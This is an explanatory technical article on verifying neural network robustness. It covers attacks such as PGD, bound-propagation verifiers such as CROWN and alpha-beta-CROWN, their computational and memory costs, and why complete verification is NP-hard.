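# The cost of verifying neural network robustness at scale: complete verifiers, attack-based checks and sampled global guarantees

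## Local robustness and the two ways to check it

Neural network verification is the study of how to prove that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a set, not only on those tested. Its most studied property is robustness, which for an image classifier means keeping the same answer when the image changes slightly. Interest in robustness began as a security problem. In 2013 two groups, one led by Battista Biggio and the other by Christian Szegedy, independently showed that small, deliberately chosen changes to an input could flip a classifier's answer. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on robust network design, describes how researchers then proposed defences and showed that they worked against known attacks, but better attacks later weakened them. This history is the main argument for seeking proofs of robustness.

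### Classifier, radius and margin

A classifier takes an input x, a list of numbers, computes a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, x has 3,072 coordinates (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each).

Most of this literature defines "slightly" using the L∞ distance, which is the largest difference in any single coordinate. The inputs within distance ε of x form a box centred on x with radius ε. Experimenters usually scale colour values to run from 0 to 1, so the common radius of 2/255 lets each colour value move up or down by two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Even if we count only the images that such a file can store, the box holds up to 5^3072 of them, which is too many to check one by one.

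A classifier is locally robust at x if it predicts the same class for every input in the box. That class need not be correct. As Brau and colleagues stress, a network that is confidently wrong at x and robust there is wrong throughout the box. Some papers, including *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026), also require that class to be the true label. The two definitions agree whenever the network classifies x correctly.

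The margin turns this into a question about one number. Let c be the predicted class at x. At any other input x′ in the box, the margin is the score of c minus the score of its nearest rival:

$$m(x') = f_c(x') - \max_{i \neq c} f_i(x')$$

While the margin is positive, c still wins. The classifier is therefore locally robust at x if the smallest margin in the box,

$$m^* = \min_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} m(x'),$$

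is greater than zero. (A margin of exactly zero is a tie, and verifiers usually ask for a strictly positive value.) Only the sign of m* matters.

For a linear classifier with two classes, m* is easy to find. The margin is a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant, and each coordinate can independently lower it by up to ε times the absolute value of its weight. So m* equals m(x) minus ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. If the margin at x is 0.5 and the weights are 2, −1 and 3, then m* is 0.2 at radius 0.05 and −0.1 at radius 0.1, so the classifier is robust only at the smaller radius.

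This calculation doesn't work for a neural network, which applies a nonlinear function between its layers. The most common is the ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The margin is then a function with many linear pieces, and its minimum may lie in any of them. Computing m* exactly is NP-hard, so practical tools bound it from below or above.

### Attacks from above, bounds from below

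Running the network on any x′ in the box gives an upper bound on m*, because m(x′) cannot be smaller than the smallest margin in the box. If m(x′) is negative, x′ is a counterexample and the classifier is not robust at x, which anyone can confirm by running the network once. A positive m(x′) does not show that the classifier is robust, because another input in the box may have a negative margin. An attack is a search for an x′ with a negative margin.

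The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of the field. It runs as follows:

1. Pick a random starting point in the box.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The loss is the error measure used in training, and it tends to grow as the margin shrinks, so the gradient shows for each coordinate which direction hurts the prediction.
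3. Move every coordinate a fixed step in the harmful direction, then push any coordinate that has left the box back to its edge (the "projection").
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops rising or the budget runs out, and restart from other random points.

In symbols, with step size s and Π for the projection, one iteration is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + s \cdot \mathrm{sgn}\, \nabla_x L(x^t, c)\right).$$

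A single step of size ε from x would reach the exact minimum for the linear classifier above. A network's gradient is reliable only near the current point, so many small steps are needed.

An attack that finds no counterexample may have missed one. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other method relying on gradients alone would do much better, but granted that isolated worse points might exist. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) showed that such points do exist by computing the exact answer for every test image on several small networks that classify handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset). For a network trained and tested at radius 0.1, PGD found an error within the box for 4.11%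 of images, while the true share was 4.38%. For a network of the same design trained and tested at radius 0.4, PGD found one for 39.22% of images, while the true share was 48.98%, so it missed a counterexample for nearly one image in ten. PGD was far more likely to miss when the nearest counterexample lay close to the edge of the box. Stronger attacks have appeared since, so these exact gaps are dated, but no attack can establish by itself that it has searched the whole box.

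Bound propagation computes a lower bound on m*. It starts from the limits on each input coordinate and derives guaranteed limits on the network's outputs, which give the bound. If the bound is positive, the classifier is robust at x, and the proof covers every point in the box. If it is zero or negative, either the classifier is not robust or the limits are too loose to show that it is.

A check can therefore end in three ways, so *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) treats a verifier as a function with three possible values.

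| Outcome | What establishes it | Which tool can deliver it |
|---|---|---|
| Disproved | One input in the box with a negative margin | An attack, or a complete verifier |
| Proved | A lower limit on the smallest margin that is above zero | Bound propagation, alone or inside a complete verifier |
| Unresolved | No counterexample found, and no positive lower limit | Nobody wants it, but any tool can end here |

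*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the field's annual contest, where one entrant, a deliberately minimal baseline named SuperSimple, combined the two tools. It runs PGD first, tries two forms of bound propagation if PGD finds nothing, and otherwise returns "unknown". The contest's main track had 3,373 problems, by no means all of them about image classifiers. SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, about 15% fewer than the 1,182 found by the winner, α,β-CROWN, but it proved only 544 properties, little more than a quarter of the winner's 1,982. Most of what a sophisticated verifier adds is therefore proofs, though part of the difference may be because SuperSimple ran on a machine without a graphics processor.

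### Sound, complete and incomplete

A verifier is sound if it never declares a non-robust input robust. An incomplete verifier, such as bound propagation on its own, is sound but may return "unknown". A complete verifier is sound and, given enough time, always determines whether the input is robust. Complete verifiers usually work by branch and bound. When the limits are too loose, the program splits the problem into cases and computes tighter limits for each one, until it has settled them all. An attack can prove that an input is not robust by finding a counterexample, but it is not a verifier, because failing to find one does not prove that the input is robust.

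A complete verifier is guaranteed to reach an answer only if it has enough time. Tjeng and colleagues point out that under a time limit, it behaves like an incomplete verifier and resolves only a fraction of the inputs. A longer limit leaves fewer inputs unresolved, but completeness doesn't guarantee how quickly that number falls.

Soundness is a property of an algorithm, and an implementation of a sound algorithm can still have bugs. *SoundnessBench* (2024) tests for them using networks with planted counterexamples that PGD and AutoAttack, a stronger battery of attacks, fail to find. A verifier that declares such an input robust must have a bug. The test exposed bugs in three well-established verifiers, including α,β-CROWN. For the 2026 contest, Ladner and colleagues list 94 wrong results or missing counterexamples for the verifier NeuralSAT and one for α,β-CROWN.

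Many verification algorithms treat the network as if it computed with exact real numbers, but it runs in finite precision and rounds its results. When the smallest margin is extremely close to zero, the verdict can depend on the software that evaluates the network. The contest organisers chose one reference program for evaluation, which makes the verdicts repeatable but does not establish which verdict is right. Rounding matters little for inputs with a comfortable margin, and a proof from a well-tested verifier remains far stronger evidence of robustness than a failed attack.

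### The bracket around true robust accuracy

Researchers summarise a network's robustness by checking each input in a test set. They want to know the true robust accuracy, which is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and on which it is locally robust at the chosen radius. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) uses the word "true" to distinguish this figure from the share that a given verifier can prove. Verifiers and attacks are both imperfect, so together they normally give a lower and an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

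Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier has proved robust. Every such input really is robust, so this number can only be too low. Accuracy under attack is the share that the network classifies correctly and on which the attack found no counterexample. Every robust input is in this group, along with some that the attack missed, so this number can only be too high. As *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) notes, a stronger attack brings it down towards the truth. Hence

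certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack,

and the width of the bracket is the share of inputs on which neither tool succeeded.

That width varies greatly with how the network was trained. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes a CIFAR-10 network trained with a method meant to make proofs easier. At radius 2/255, its certified accuracy was 65.08% and its accuracy under attack was 68.39%, so its true robust accuracy lies within a range of about three percentage points. The network had learned from a "teacher" network trained only to withstand attacks. The teacher scored higher both under attack (72.41%) and on unaltered images (88.67% against 79.21%), but the paper puts its certified accuracy at roughly zero.

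That zero is extrapolated from the first ten images. The verifier failed on all of them, and the experimenters stopped there. Ten failures in a row would not be very surprising even if the verifier could prove robustness for a quarter of the test set. Still, the bracket is at least about 46 points wide on any reasonable reading. The teacher may well be the more robust of the two networks, but we cannot tell from these figures.

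The same problem appears between networks that are much more alike. Ladner and colleagues include results for two CIFAR-10 networks, one a widened version of the other, both trained for provable robustness at radius 2/255. The narrower network has a certified accuracy of 66.04%, with 6.58% of test inputs unresolved. The wider one has 60.28%, with 14.33% unresolved. If every unresolved input turned out to be robust, the narrower network would reach 72.62% and the wider one 74.61%. These results therefore don't establish which network is more robust, because certified accuracy depends partly on how easy a network is to verify.

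### Beyond the test set

All these scores describe a fixed list of inputs. A proof of robustness at one photograph does not establish robustness at the next, and a classifier in use receives photographs that were not in any test set. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that designers ideally want to understand robustness around all the relevant inputs and are seldom interested in a single box.

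A classifier that predicts more than one class cannot be robust at every possible input, because its prediction must change somewhere, and inputs close enough to that decision boundary are not robust. A useful claim about the whole network must therefore cover only inputs of interest or allow for some failures.

One way to get such a claim is to build the network so that its scores provably cannot change faster than a known rate L, its Lipschitz constant. If no score can change by more than L times the L∞ distance, a theorem that Brau and colleagues present implies that the predicted class cannot change within a radius equal to the margin at x divided by 2L. Computing this radius takes a single run of the network. For a network trained in the ordinary way, though, the easily computed value of L is usually such an overestimate that the guaranteed radius is tiny.

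Sampling leaves the network unchanged. It draws inputs at random, runs a local check on each, and uses the results to infer how common non-robust inputs are in the distribution they were drawn from. The total compute is the number of inputs drawn times the compute per check, and a check that proves robustness takes more compute than one that only tries to disprove it.

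## How CROWN-type verifiers bound a network's output, and what one pass costs

An attack step follows one input through the network and back, while bound propagation has to cover every input in the box. The versions of bound propagation that give useful bounds must first compute guaranteed limits on every neuron between the input and the output, which takes most of the computation in a single pass.

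α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 contest, builds on an algorithm called CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. Some notation is needed to follow it. From here on, L is the number of layers in the network and n is the number of neurons in each. Every neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies the ReLU. For layer k, with the weights in a matrix W and the constants in a vector b,

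$$y^{(k)} = W^{(k)} z^{(k-1)} + b^{(k)}, \qquad z^{(k)} = \mathrm{ReLU}(y^{(k)}), \qquad z^{(0)} = x'.$$

So y holds the neurons' inputs and z their outputs. The last layer has no ReLU and produces the class scores.

The highest-scoring rival class, which sets the margin, can change within the box, so a verifier bounds the difference between the predicted class's score and each rival's separately, or nine differences for a ten-class problem. As Zhang and colleagues note, subtracting the two classes' weights first and bounding the difference directly can give tighter bounds. Bounding the two scores separately would pair the worst case of one with the worst case of the other, even if no single input produces both.

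### Interval bounds

The simplest method, interval bound propagation (IBP), pushes a lower limit l and an upper limit u through the network layer by layer. A weighted sum is smallest when the terms with positive weights sit at their lower limits and the terms with negative weights sit at their upper limits. If W⁺ contains only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere, the limits on a layer's inputs are

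$$l_y = W^+ l_z + W^- u_z + b, \qquad u_y = W^+ u_z + W^- l_z + b.$$

A ReLU then turns the limits l and u into max(0, l) and max(0, u).

A network with two inputs and two ReLU neurons shows what this method loses. Let its margin be

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 2.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2),$$

and let the box have its centre at (0, 0) and radius 1, so that both inputs run from −1 to 1. The margin is smallest where the two ReLUs have their largest total. If both sums are positive, the total is 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one is positive, the total is that sum alone, which is also at most 2. The true minimum is therefore 0.5, and the network is robust on this box.

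IBP finds that each sum lies between −2 and 2, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 2, and f is at least 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that f is positive. For f to reach −1.5, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ would both have to equal 2, which requires x₁ = 2, outside the box. The bound is loose because IBP keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron and ignores the fact that the two neurons share their inputs.

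The error compounds from layer to layer, and the width of the intervals can grow geometrically with depth (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*). IBP is attractive because it takes little compute. It computes two numbers per neuron where an ordinary run of the network computes one, so both take compute of the same order (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020, *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*). Xu, Shi and colleagues add that IBP alone is generally too loose for networks that were not trained with proofs in mind.

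### Linear bounds and the backward pass

CROWN bounds the margin by a linear function of the network's input, which preserves the connection between neurons that share inputs. To do this, it must replace every ReLU with linear bounds.

Often this costs nothing. If a neuron's input y can't be negative anywhere in the box, its ReLU simply returns y, and if y can't be positive, its ReLU returns 0. Only an unstable neuron, whose limits satisfy l < 0 < u, needs an approximation. CROWN encloses its ReLU between two lines:

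$$\alpha y \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(y) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(y - l), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, at (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line passes through the origin, and every slope α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound. CROWN picks the slope that minimizes the area between the line and the ReLU. That area is αl²/2 on the negative side plus (1 − α)u²/2 on the positive side, so it is smallest at α = 1 if u is at least as large as |l|, and at α = 0 otherwise.

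With these lines in hand, CROWN works backwards from the output:

1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, plus a constant.
2. Replace each output by a line in that neuron's input. Where the weight is positive, use the lower line. Where it is negative, use the upper line. Either replacement can only lower the total, so the result stays a valid lower bound.
3. Substitute the formula for the neurons' inputs, which turns the expression into a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs.
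4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the network's input remains.

If the row vector a holds the current weights, one round of steps 2 and 3 is

$$a^{(k-1)} = a^{(k)} D^{(k)} W^{(k)},$$

where D is a diagonal matrix holding the slopes chosen in step 2. The constants add up separately into a single number d. At the end, the margin at every x′ in the box is at least a·x′ + d. The smallest value of this expression has the same form as for the linear classifier in the previous section:

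$$m^* \;\ge\; a \cdot x + d - \varepsilon \sum_i |a_i|.$$

In the two-neuron example, both ReLUs have weight −1 in the margin, so both need the upper line. With l = −2 and u = 2, that line is y/2 + 1. Hence

$$f \;\ge\; 2.5 - \left(\tfrac{x_1 + x_2}{2} + 1\right) - \left(\tfrac{x_1 - x_2}{2} + 1\right) = 0.5 - x_1 \;\ge\; -0.5.$$

The x₂ terms cancel, which could not happen with intervals, so CROWN recovers half of the tightness IBP lost. Its lower bound of −0.5 is still negative, so it can't prove robustness.

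Repeating the calculation for a box of any radius ε around the same centre shows how the two methods' bounds loosen as the box grows.

| | Lower limit on f at radius ε | Value at ε = 1 | Proves robustness for ε below |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 2.5 − 4ε | −1.5 | 0.625 |
| CROWN | 2.5 − 3ε | −0.5 | 0.833 |
| True minimum | 2.5 − 2ε | 0.5 | 1.25 |

At a small radius, all three give the same verdict. The gap widens in proportion to ε because the upper line is furthest above the ReLU at y = 0, and that distance grows with l and u. In a larger network, the gap also widens because more neurons become unstable as the box grows, and each unstable neuron needs an approximation.

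### Tuning the slopes

CROWN's rule chooses each neuron's lower line in isolation, but the best slope depends on how the rest of the network uses that neuron's output. For example, the function g(x) = ReLU(x) − kx, with k between 0 and 1, has a minimum of 0 on the interval from −1 to 1. Bounding the ReLU below by the line αx gives g ≥ (α − k)x, whose smallest value is −|α − k|. CROWN's rule sets α = 1 because the interval is symmetric, which gives a lower bound of k − 1. For k = 0 that bound is −1, although a ReLU is never negative and IBP would return 0. Setting α = k gives the true minimum for every such k.

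α-CROWN treats the slopes as variables and looks for the values that give the highest lower bound. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Fast and Complete*. If B(x′, α) is the linear lower bound that the backward pass produces for a given set of slopes, α-CROWN computes

$$\max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} \; \min_{x' \text{ in the box}} B(x', \alpha).$$

The inner minimum has the closed form given above. For the outer maximum, the program takes projected gradient steps on the slopes α, much as PGD does on the image. Every choice of α yields a true lower bound, so the tuning, unlike an attack, gives a valid result whenever it stops.

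Before α-CROWN, complete verifiers usually computed their bounds by linear programming. They let each unstable ReLU take any value in the triangle formed by the upper line, the horizontal axis and the line z = y, and used a general-purpose solver to find the smallest margin. Xu, Zhang and colleagues explain that if the limits l and u of every hidden neuron stay fixed, the best choice of slopes gives exactly the solver's answer. Tuning all the slopes together can do better, because the limits on later neurons depend on the slopes used in earlier layers and can narrow as those slopes change, while the solver keeps the limits fixed. On a GPU (graphics processor), the tuning can run about 10 to 100 times faster than the solver.

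None of this helps in the two-neuron example. Both ReLUs have negative weights in the margin, so the bound uses only their upper lines, which contain no α. Tuning also can't narrow the neurons' limits, because −2 and 2 are already exact. A linear-programming solver would return the same bound, −0.5.

Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, attribute the remaining gap to two sources, the choice of lines and the set of neuron inputs on which the lines must hold. Within a single layer, α-CROWN removes all of the gap due to the choice of lines. But it requires the lines to hold for every combination of neuron inputs between the limits, including combinations that no network input can produce.

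In the example, the limits describe a square in which y₁ and y₂ each run from −2 to 2, but the pairs the network can produce fill only the diamond inside it where |y₁| + |y₂| is at most 2. Over the whole square, the tightest linear upper bound with these slopes on the sum of the two ReLUs is (y₁ + y₂)/2 + 2. Over the diamond, the constant can drop from 2 to 1, which by itself raises the lower bound on f from −0.5 to 0.5, the true minimum.

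Describing such shapes exactly takes a lot of computation in a real network. Chiu and colleagues developed a way to use them with less computation for Euclidean distance, where boxes are a particularly poor fit, and report certified accuracy gains of 17% to 57.5% over earlier methods on five networks. For the L∞ distance, α,β-CROWN mainly relies on splitting unstable neurons into cases, although Ladner and colleagues list other tightening techniques among its components.

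### Counting operations

The lines for a hidden neuron depend on its limits l and u, which the verifier must compute first. This is easy in the first layer, because a neuron's input there is exactly linear in the network's input. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a paper by developers of α,β-CROWN, describes the options for later layers. The simplest and tightest is to treat each hidden neuron as if it were the output and run the backward pass from there. The verifier works layer by layer from the front, since each layer's limits require the lines of all earlier layers.

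This requirement determines how much computation the verifier needs. For comparison, in an ordinary run of the network, each layer multiplies a vector of n numbers by an n × n matrix. This takes n² multiplications per layer, or Ln² for L layers. Computing a gradient takes about as much again, so one PGD step takes about 2Ln² multiplications, which is of order Ln².

A backward bound pass for one neuron in layer k also carries a vector of n numbers through the layers, at n² multiplications per layer, so it takes about kn². There are n neurons in the layer, which makes kn³. Adding up the layers gives

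$$n^3 (1 + 2 + \dots + L) \approx \tfrac{1}{2} L^2 n^3,$$

and computing upper as well as lower limits brings the total to about L²n³. Zhang and colleagues derive the same order of growth in the original paper, where it appears as O(m²n³) for m layers. Müller, Serre and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, reach it independently for DeepPoly, a closely related algorithm whose bounds are as tight as CROWN's.

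A full CROWN pass takes about L²n³ multiplications and an ordinary run of the network takes Ln², so one pass requires about as much arithmetic as running the network once for each of its Ln neurons. For a network with six layers of 500 neurons, an ordinary run takes 1.5 million multiplications and a CROWN pass about 4.5 billion. An attack with 1,000 gradient steps would need about 3 billion, so a thorough attack and a single CROWN pass take comparable amounts of arithmetic on a network this small. CROWN's arithmetic grows faster with network size. Doubling the width multiplies the arithmetic in an attack step by four and in a CROWN pass by eight, while doubling the depth multiplies them by two and four, respectively.

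Li and colleagues also write that bound propagation takes about as long as an ordinary gradient computation. They are describing one backward pass for one output, with the intermediate limits already available, so this is consistent with the count above. Xu, Shi and colleagues compare several ways of obtaining those limits, and the choice changes the amount of computation by orders of magnitude. The table applies their estimates to two CIFAR-10 networks from Müller and colleagues' experiments, one with 3,010 neurons and one with about 558,000. It leaves out constant factors and any savings from the network's structure.

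| Method | Cost in network runs | 3,010 neurons | 558,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP throughout | A small constant | A few | A few |
| IBP for hidden neurons, backward pass for the output | Number of classes | 10 | 10 |
| Linear bounds carried forwards from the input | Number of input coordinates | 3,072 | 3,072 |
| Full CROWN | Number of neurons | 3,010 | 558,000 |

The method in the second row takes less computation, but it can prove far less. Müller and colleagues compared a verifier of that kind, CROWN-IBP, with their own program GPUPoly, which computes the full bounds. On three networks trained in the ordinary way, GPUPoly proved robustness for 20,695 of 25,352 correctly classified images, and CROWN-IBP for none. On a network trained specifically to make interval-based bounds tight, GPUPoly proved robustness for 3,298 of 4,540 images and CROWN-IBP for 3,289. The quicker intermediate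 limits therefore work on networks trained for them, but proving anything about an ordinary network often requires at least the full pass.

Two common uses multiply the computation a single pass needs. One is tuning the slopes, which requires a new bound and its gradient at every step, and Xu, Zhang and colleagues plot runs of up to 200 steps. If the tuning includes the hidden neurons' limits, each step repeats the slowest part of the calculation. The other use is finding the largest radius at which a proof succeeds, rather than checking a single radius. The lines change with the radius, so Zhang and colleagues search by repeated halving and redo the whole pass for every radius they try. In 2018 this took about a minute on one processor core for a network with more than 10,000 neurons.

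### Convolution, GPUs and stable neurons

The L²n³ count assumes that every neuron connects to every neuron in the previous layer. Image classifiers are mostly convolutional, so each neuron takes input from only a small patch of the previous layer. Nearly all entries of the matrix W are then zero, and a program that skips them avoids most of the work in the first steps of the backward pass.

The saving shrinks as the pass goes further back. A neuron that reads a 3 × 3 patch depends on a 5 × 5 patch one layer earlier and a 7 × 7 patch before that. Müller and colleagues give the general rule. If the current patch has width w, and the next layer back uses filters of width f that move s positions at a time, the new width is

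$$(w - 1)\,s + f.$$

With 3 × 3 filters that move one position at a time, the patch covers a whole 32 × 32 image after 16 layers, and sooner if the filters take larger steps. Each patch also includes all of the layer's channels, which are the feature maps it computes in parallel. In a shallow network, convolution therefore makes a pass require much less computation than the formula gives, but the reduction is smaller in a deep network. Convolutional networks also tend to have many neurons, and each may need its own backward pass.

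A GPU performs the same number of operations but runs many of them at once. Backward passes for neurons in the same layer don't depend on each other, so a program can stack their weight vectors into one matrix and multiply it by W in a single operation, which is the kind of work GPUs do best. On a digit classifier with 88,000 neurons, the median time per image was 271 seconds for DeepPoly on a multi-core processor and 0.266 seconds for GPUPoly. Part of that speedup comes from skipping unnecessary work, as described below. GPUs also speed up attacks, since a program can attack a large batch of images together, so the hardware alone doesn't make proving robustness as fast as attacking.

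GPUPoly skips work on stable neurons, whose inputs can't change sign. The ReLU of a stable neuron is exactly linear, so tighter bounds on its input would make no difference. GPUPoly therefore starts with IBP, a quick interval calculation, and runs backward passes only for the neurons whose sign is still uncertain. It checks again during each pass and drops any neuron whose sign has become certain. The final bounds are as tight as if it had run every backward pass in full.

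How much this saves depends heavily on how the network was trained. Müller and colleagues tested two CIFAR-10 networks of the same design, an 18-layer residual network with about 558,000 neurons. One had been trained to make proofs easy, and its median time per image was 16.9 milliseconds at radius 8/255. The other had been trained only to withstand PGD, and its median was 397 seconds at radius 1/500, about one sixteenth as large. The second median is more than 20,000 times the first, so a network's size alone is a poor guide to how long a pass will take.

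For networks trained in the ordinary way or against PGD, the times were roughly normally distributed across images. For networks trained to make proofs easy, the pass was very fast on most images, but on a few the shortcut failed and the pass took orders of magnitude longer. For these networks, the median understates the total time for a large sample, because the total depends on the mean.

GPUPoly's times also include the work of rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so that its proofs hold for the network as computed in finite precision. Many verifiers leave out this safeguard. Müller and colleagues report that it doubles the memory required and more than doubles the number of arithmetic operations.

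### Memory as a second limit

A verifier can run out of memory long before it runs out of time. An attack stores roughly one number per neuron for each image. The backward pass stores a vector of weights for every neuron whose limits it is computing, so for one layer of n neurons it may need n × n numbers. A convolutional layer with 32 channels of 32 × 32 neurons has 32,768 neurons. For a single image, at four bytes per number, an attack needs about 131 kilobytes to store that layer's outputs, while a full matrix of backward weights takes 4.3 gigabytes.

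Müller and colleagues found that implementations built on standard machine-learning libraries, which store these matrices in full, ran out of memory at around 170,000 neurons. GPUPoly stores only the patches that affect the result. If the matrix is still too large, GPUPoly processes it a few rows at a time, which saves memory but reduces how much the GPU can compute in parallel.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried to ease the limit by splitting the calculation across two GPUs. They adapted two techniques for training large models and added them to the software behind α,β-CROWN. Their most demanding test used a network with 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, whose weights alone fill about 4 GB. Running CROWN on a batch of 2,048 inputs used 26.8 GB on one GPU, more than the 24 GB that Ladner and colleagues report for the largest GPU available to entrants in the 2026 contest.

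Tensor parallelism, the more aggressive of the two techniques, splits both the network's weights and the matrices of the backward pass between the GPUs. This cut the memory needed to 13.5 GB per GPU, almost exactly half. The total is no smaller, but each GPU's share would fit on the contest's hardware.

This technique gives looser bounds for deeper networks. Computing tight bounds for a hidden neuron would require the GPUs to exchange data at every step, so the implementation uses IBP instead for neurons inside the divided layers. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested this on digit classifiers from an earlier contest, with layers of 256 neurons and a radius of 0.02. The bounds matched those from a single GPU up to rounding with two layers, but were off by as much as 5.6 with four layers and 792 with six. They were still valid, but a lower bound that is hundreds of units too low is unlikely to prove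 anything about a margin.

Fully sharded data parallelism, the other technique, divides only the storage of the weights. Each GPU keeps half of every weight matrix, fetches the other half just before it needs it, and then discards that half. Every GPU performs the same arithmetic as before, so the bounds are bit-for-bit identical. The memory saving is smaller as a result. Peak memory fell by 34–39% on networks with layers of 4,096 or 8,192 neurons, but there was no worthwhile saving at widths of 1,024 or below. Each additional GPU would help less than the last, because every GPU still holds the backward pass's matrices in full.

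During branch and bound, α-CROWN's slopes fill the memory, and neither technique addresses them. α-CROWN tunes a separate set of slopes for each case and each rival class, and it has to keep all of them. For a small digit classifier with 1.5 MB of weights, the slopes took up about 1.5 GB when the verifier processed 4,096 cases at once. Sharing out the weights saved no memory there and added about 4 MB of overhead. On a larger network for CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in a hundred classes, the weights took about 95 MB and the slopes more than 4 GB, even though α-CROWN proved the property without splitting it into cases.

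The study covers only two GPUs and does not measure speed. Still, the slopes take up so much more memory than the weights that the memory needed to store a network should generally be a poor guide to the memory needed to verify it. On a given GPU, the slopes limit how many cases the verifier can bound at once. Reducing the batch from 4,096 cases to 512 cut the digit classifier's peak memory from 1,537 MB to 212 MB, but the verifier then needs eight times as many rounds for the same number of cases.

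## Why a complete answer can need exponentially many passes

The work in one pass of bound propagation grows polynomially with the network's size. When one pass leaves an input unresolved, a complete verifier has to run more passes, and the number of passes can double with every unstable neuron. Better engineering has postponed this growth, but complexity theory gives good reason to think no algorithm can avoid it on every network.

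### NP-completeness and the SAT ReLU networks

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex*, which introduced one of the early complete verifiers, that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether a network has an input that satisfies one given set of linear inequalities and whose output satisfies another. Local robustness has this form. The input inequalities describe the box, and the output inequality holds when a given rival class scores at least as high as the predicted one.

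NP-completeness means that the problem is in NP, so a computer can quickly confirm a "yes" answer from a short certificate. The problem is also NP-hard, so any other problem in NP can be quickly translated into it. An algorithm that solved every instance in polynomial time could therefore be used to solve thousands of other problems in polynomial time, and few researchers expect such an algorithm to exist.

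Katz and colleagues argued that verification is hard by translating 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic, into a verification problem. A 3-SAT formula has variables that can be true or false, and clauses of three terms each, such as "a or b or not c". The problem is to decide whether some assignment makes every clause true.

The annual verification contest includes SAT ReLU, a benchmark of networks made from such formulas. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes the construction. With 1 for true and 0 for false, each clause has a neuron that computes ReLU(1 − the number of true terms), which is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. For example, the neuron for "a or b or not c" computes ReLU(c − a − b), which is 1 only when a and b are 0 and c is 1. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of all the clause neurons, so it equals 1 exactly when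 every clause holds.

A network's inputs are real numbers, however, and setting every variable to ½ would satisfy any clause with two or more terms. To rule this out, the network has two more neurons for each variable x, which together compute

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1).$$

For x between 0 and 1, this is the smaller of x and 1 − x, so it is zero only at 0 and 1. The second output adds up these terms. The formula has a solution exactly when some input with coordinates between 0 and 1 gives a first output of 1 and a second output of 0. A verifier that rules out such an input has therefore proved that the formula has no solution. A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with one hidden layer of c + 2v neurons.

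The original proof had a flaw at this point, because its test for fractional values accepts every number between 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, fixed this flaw and a gap in the argument that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues had used the input as the certificate without showing that it can always be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange's certificate instead lists which ReLUs are active (passing their input on) and which are inactive (returning zero). Once that list is fixed, the network is linear, so linear programming answers the question in polynomial time. They also proved that the problem stays NP-hard with one hidden layer and a single output.

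### What hardness implies for trained networks

The theorem concerns the worst case over all possible networks, so it does not imply that a particular trained classifier is hard to verify at a particular image. Even networks made from logic formulas can be easier to verify than their size suggests. The benchmark in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* contains 96 such networks, with up to 144 variables and 864 clauses, so the largest has 1,152 hidden neurons and about 2 × 10^43 possible assignments. Half the formulas have no solution. The program that generates the unsolvable formulas starts from the contradiction "x and not x" and repeatedly replaces some clause C with the pair "C or y" and "C or not y". Undoing the replacements leads back to the contradiction, so each of these formulas has a refutation with about as many steps as it has clauses, though a verifier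 still has to find it.

Sälzer and Lange's certificate also shows that the difficulty comes from the number of possible combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. If the number of ReLUs is bounded, a program can solve the problem in polynomial time by trying every combination. Inside a given box, only the unstable neurons can be either active or inactive, so with k unstable neurons there are at most 2^k combinations to try, however large the rest of the network is.

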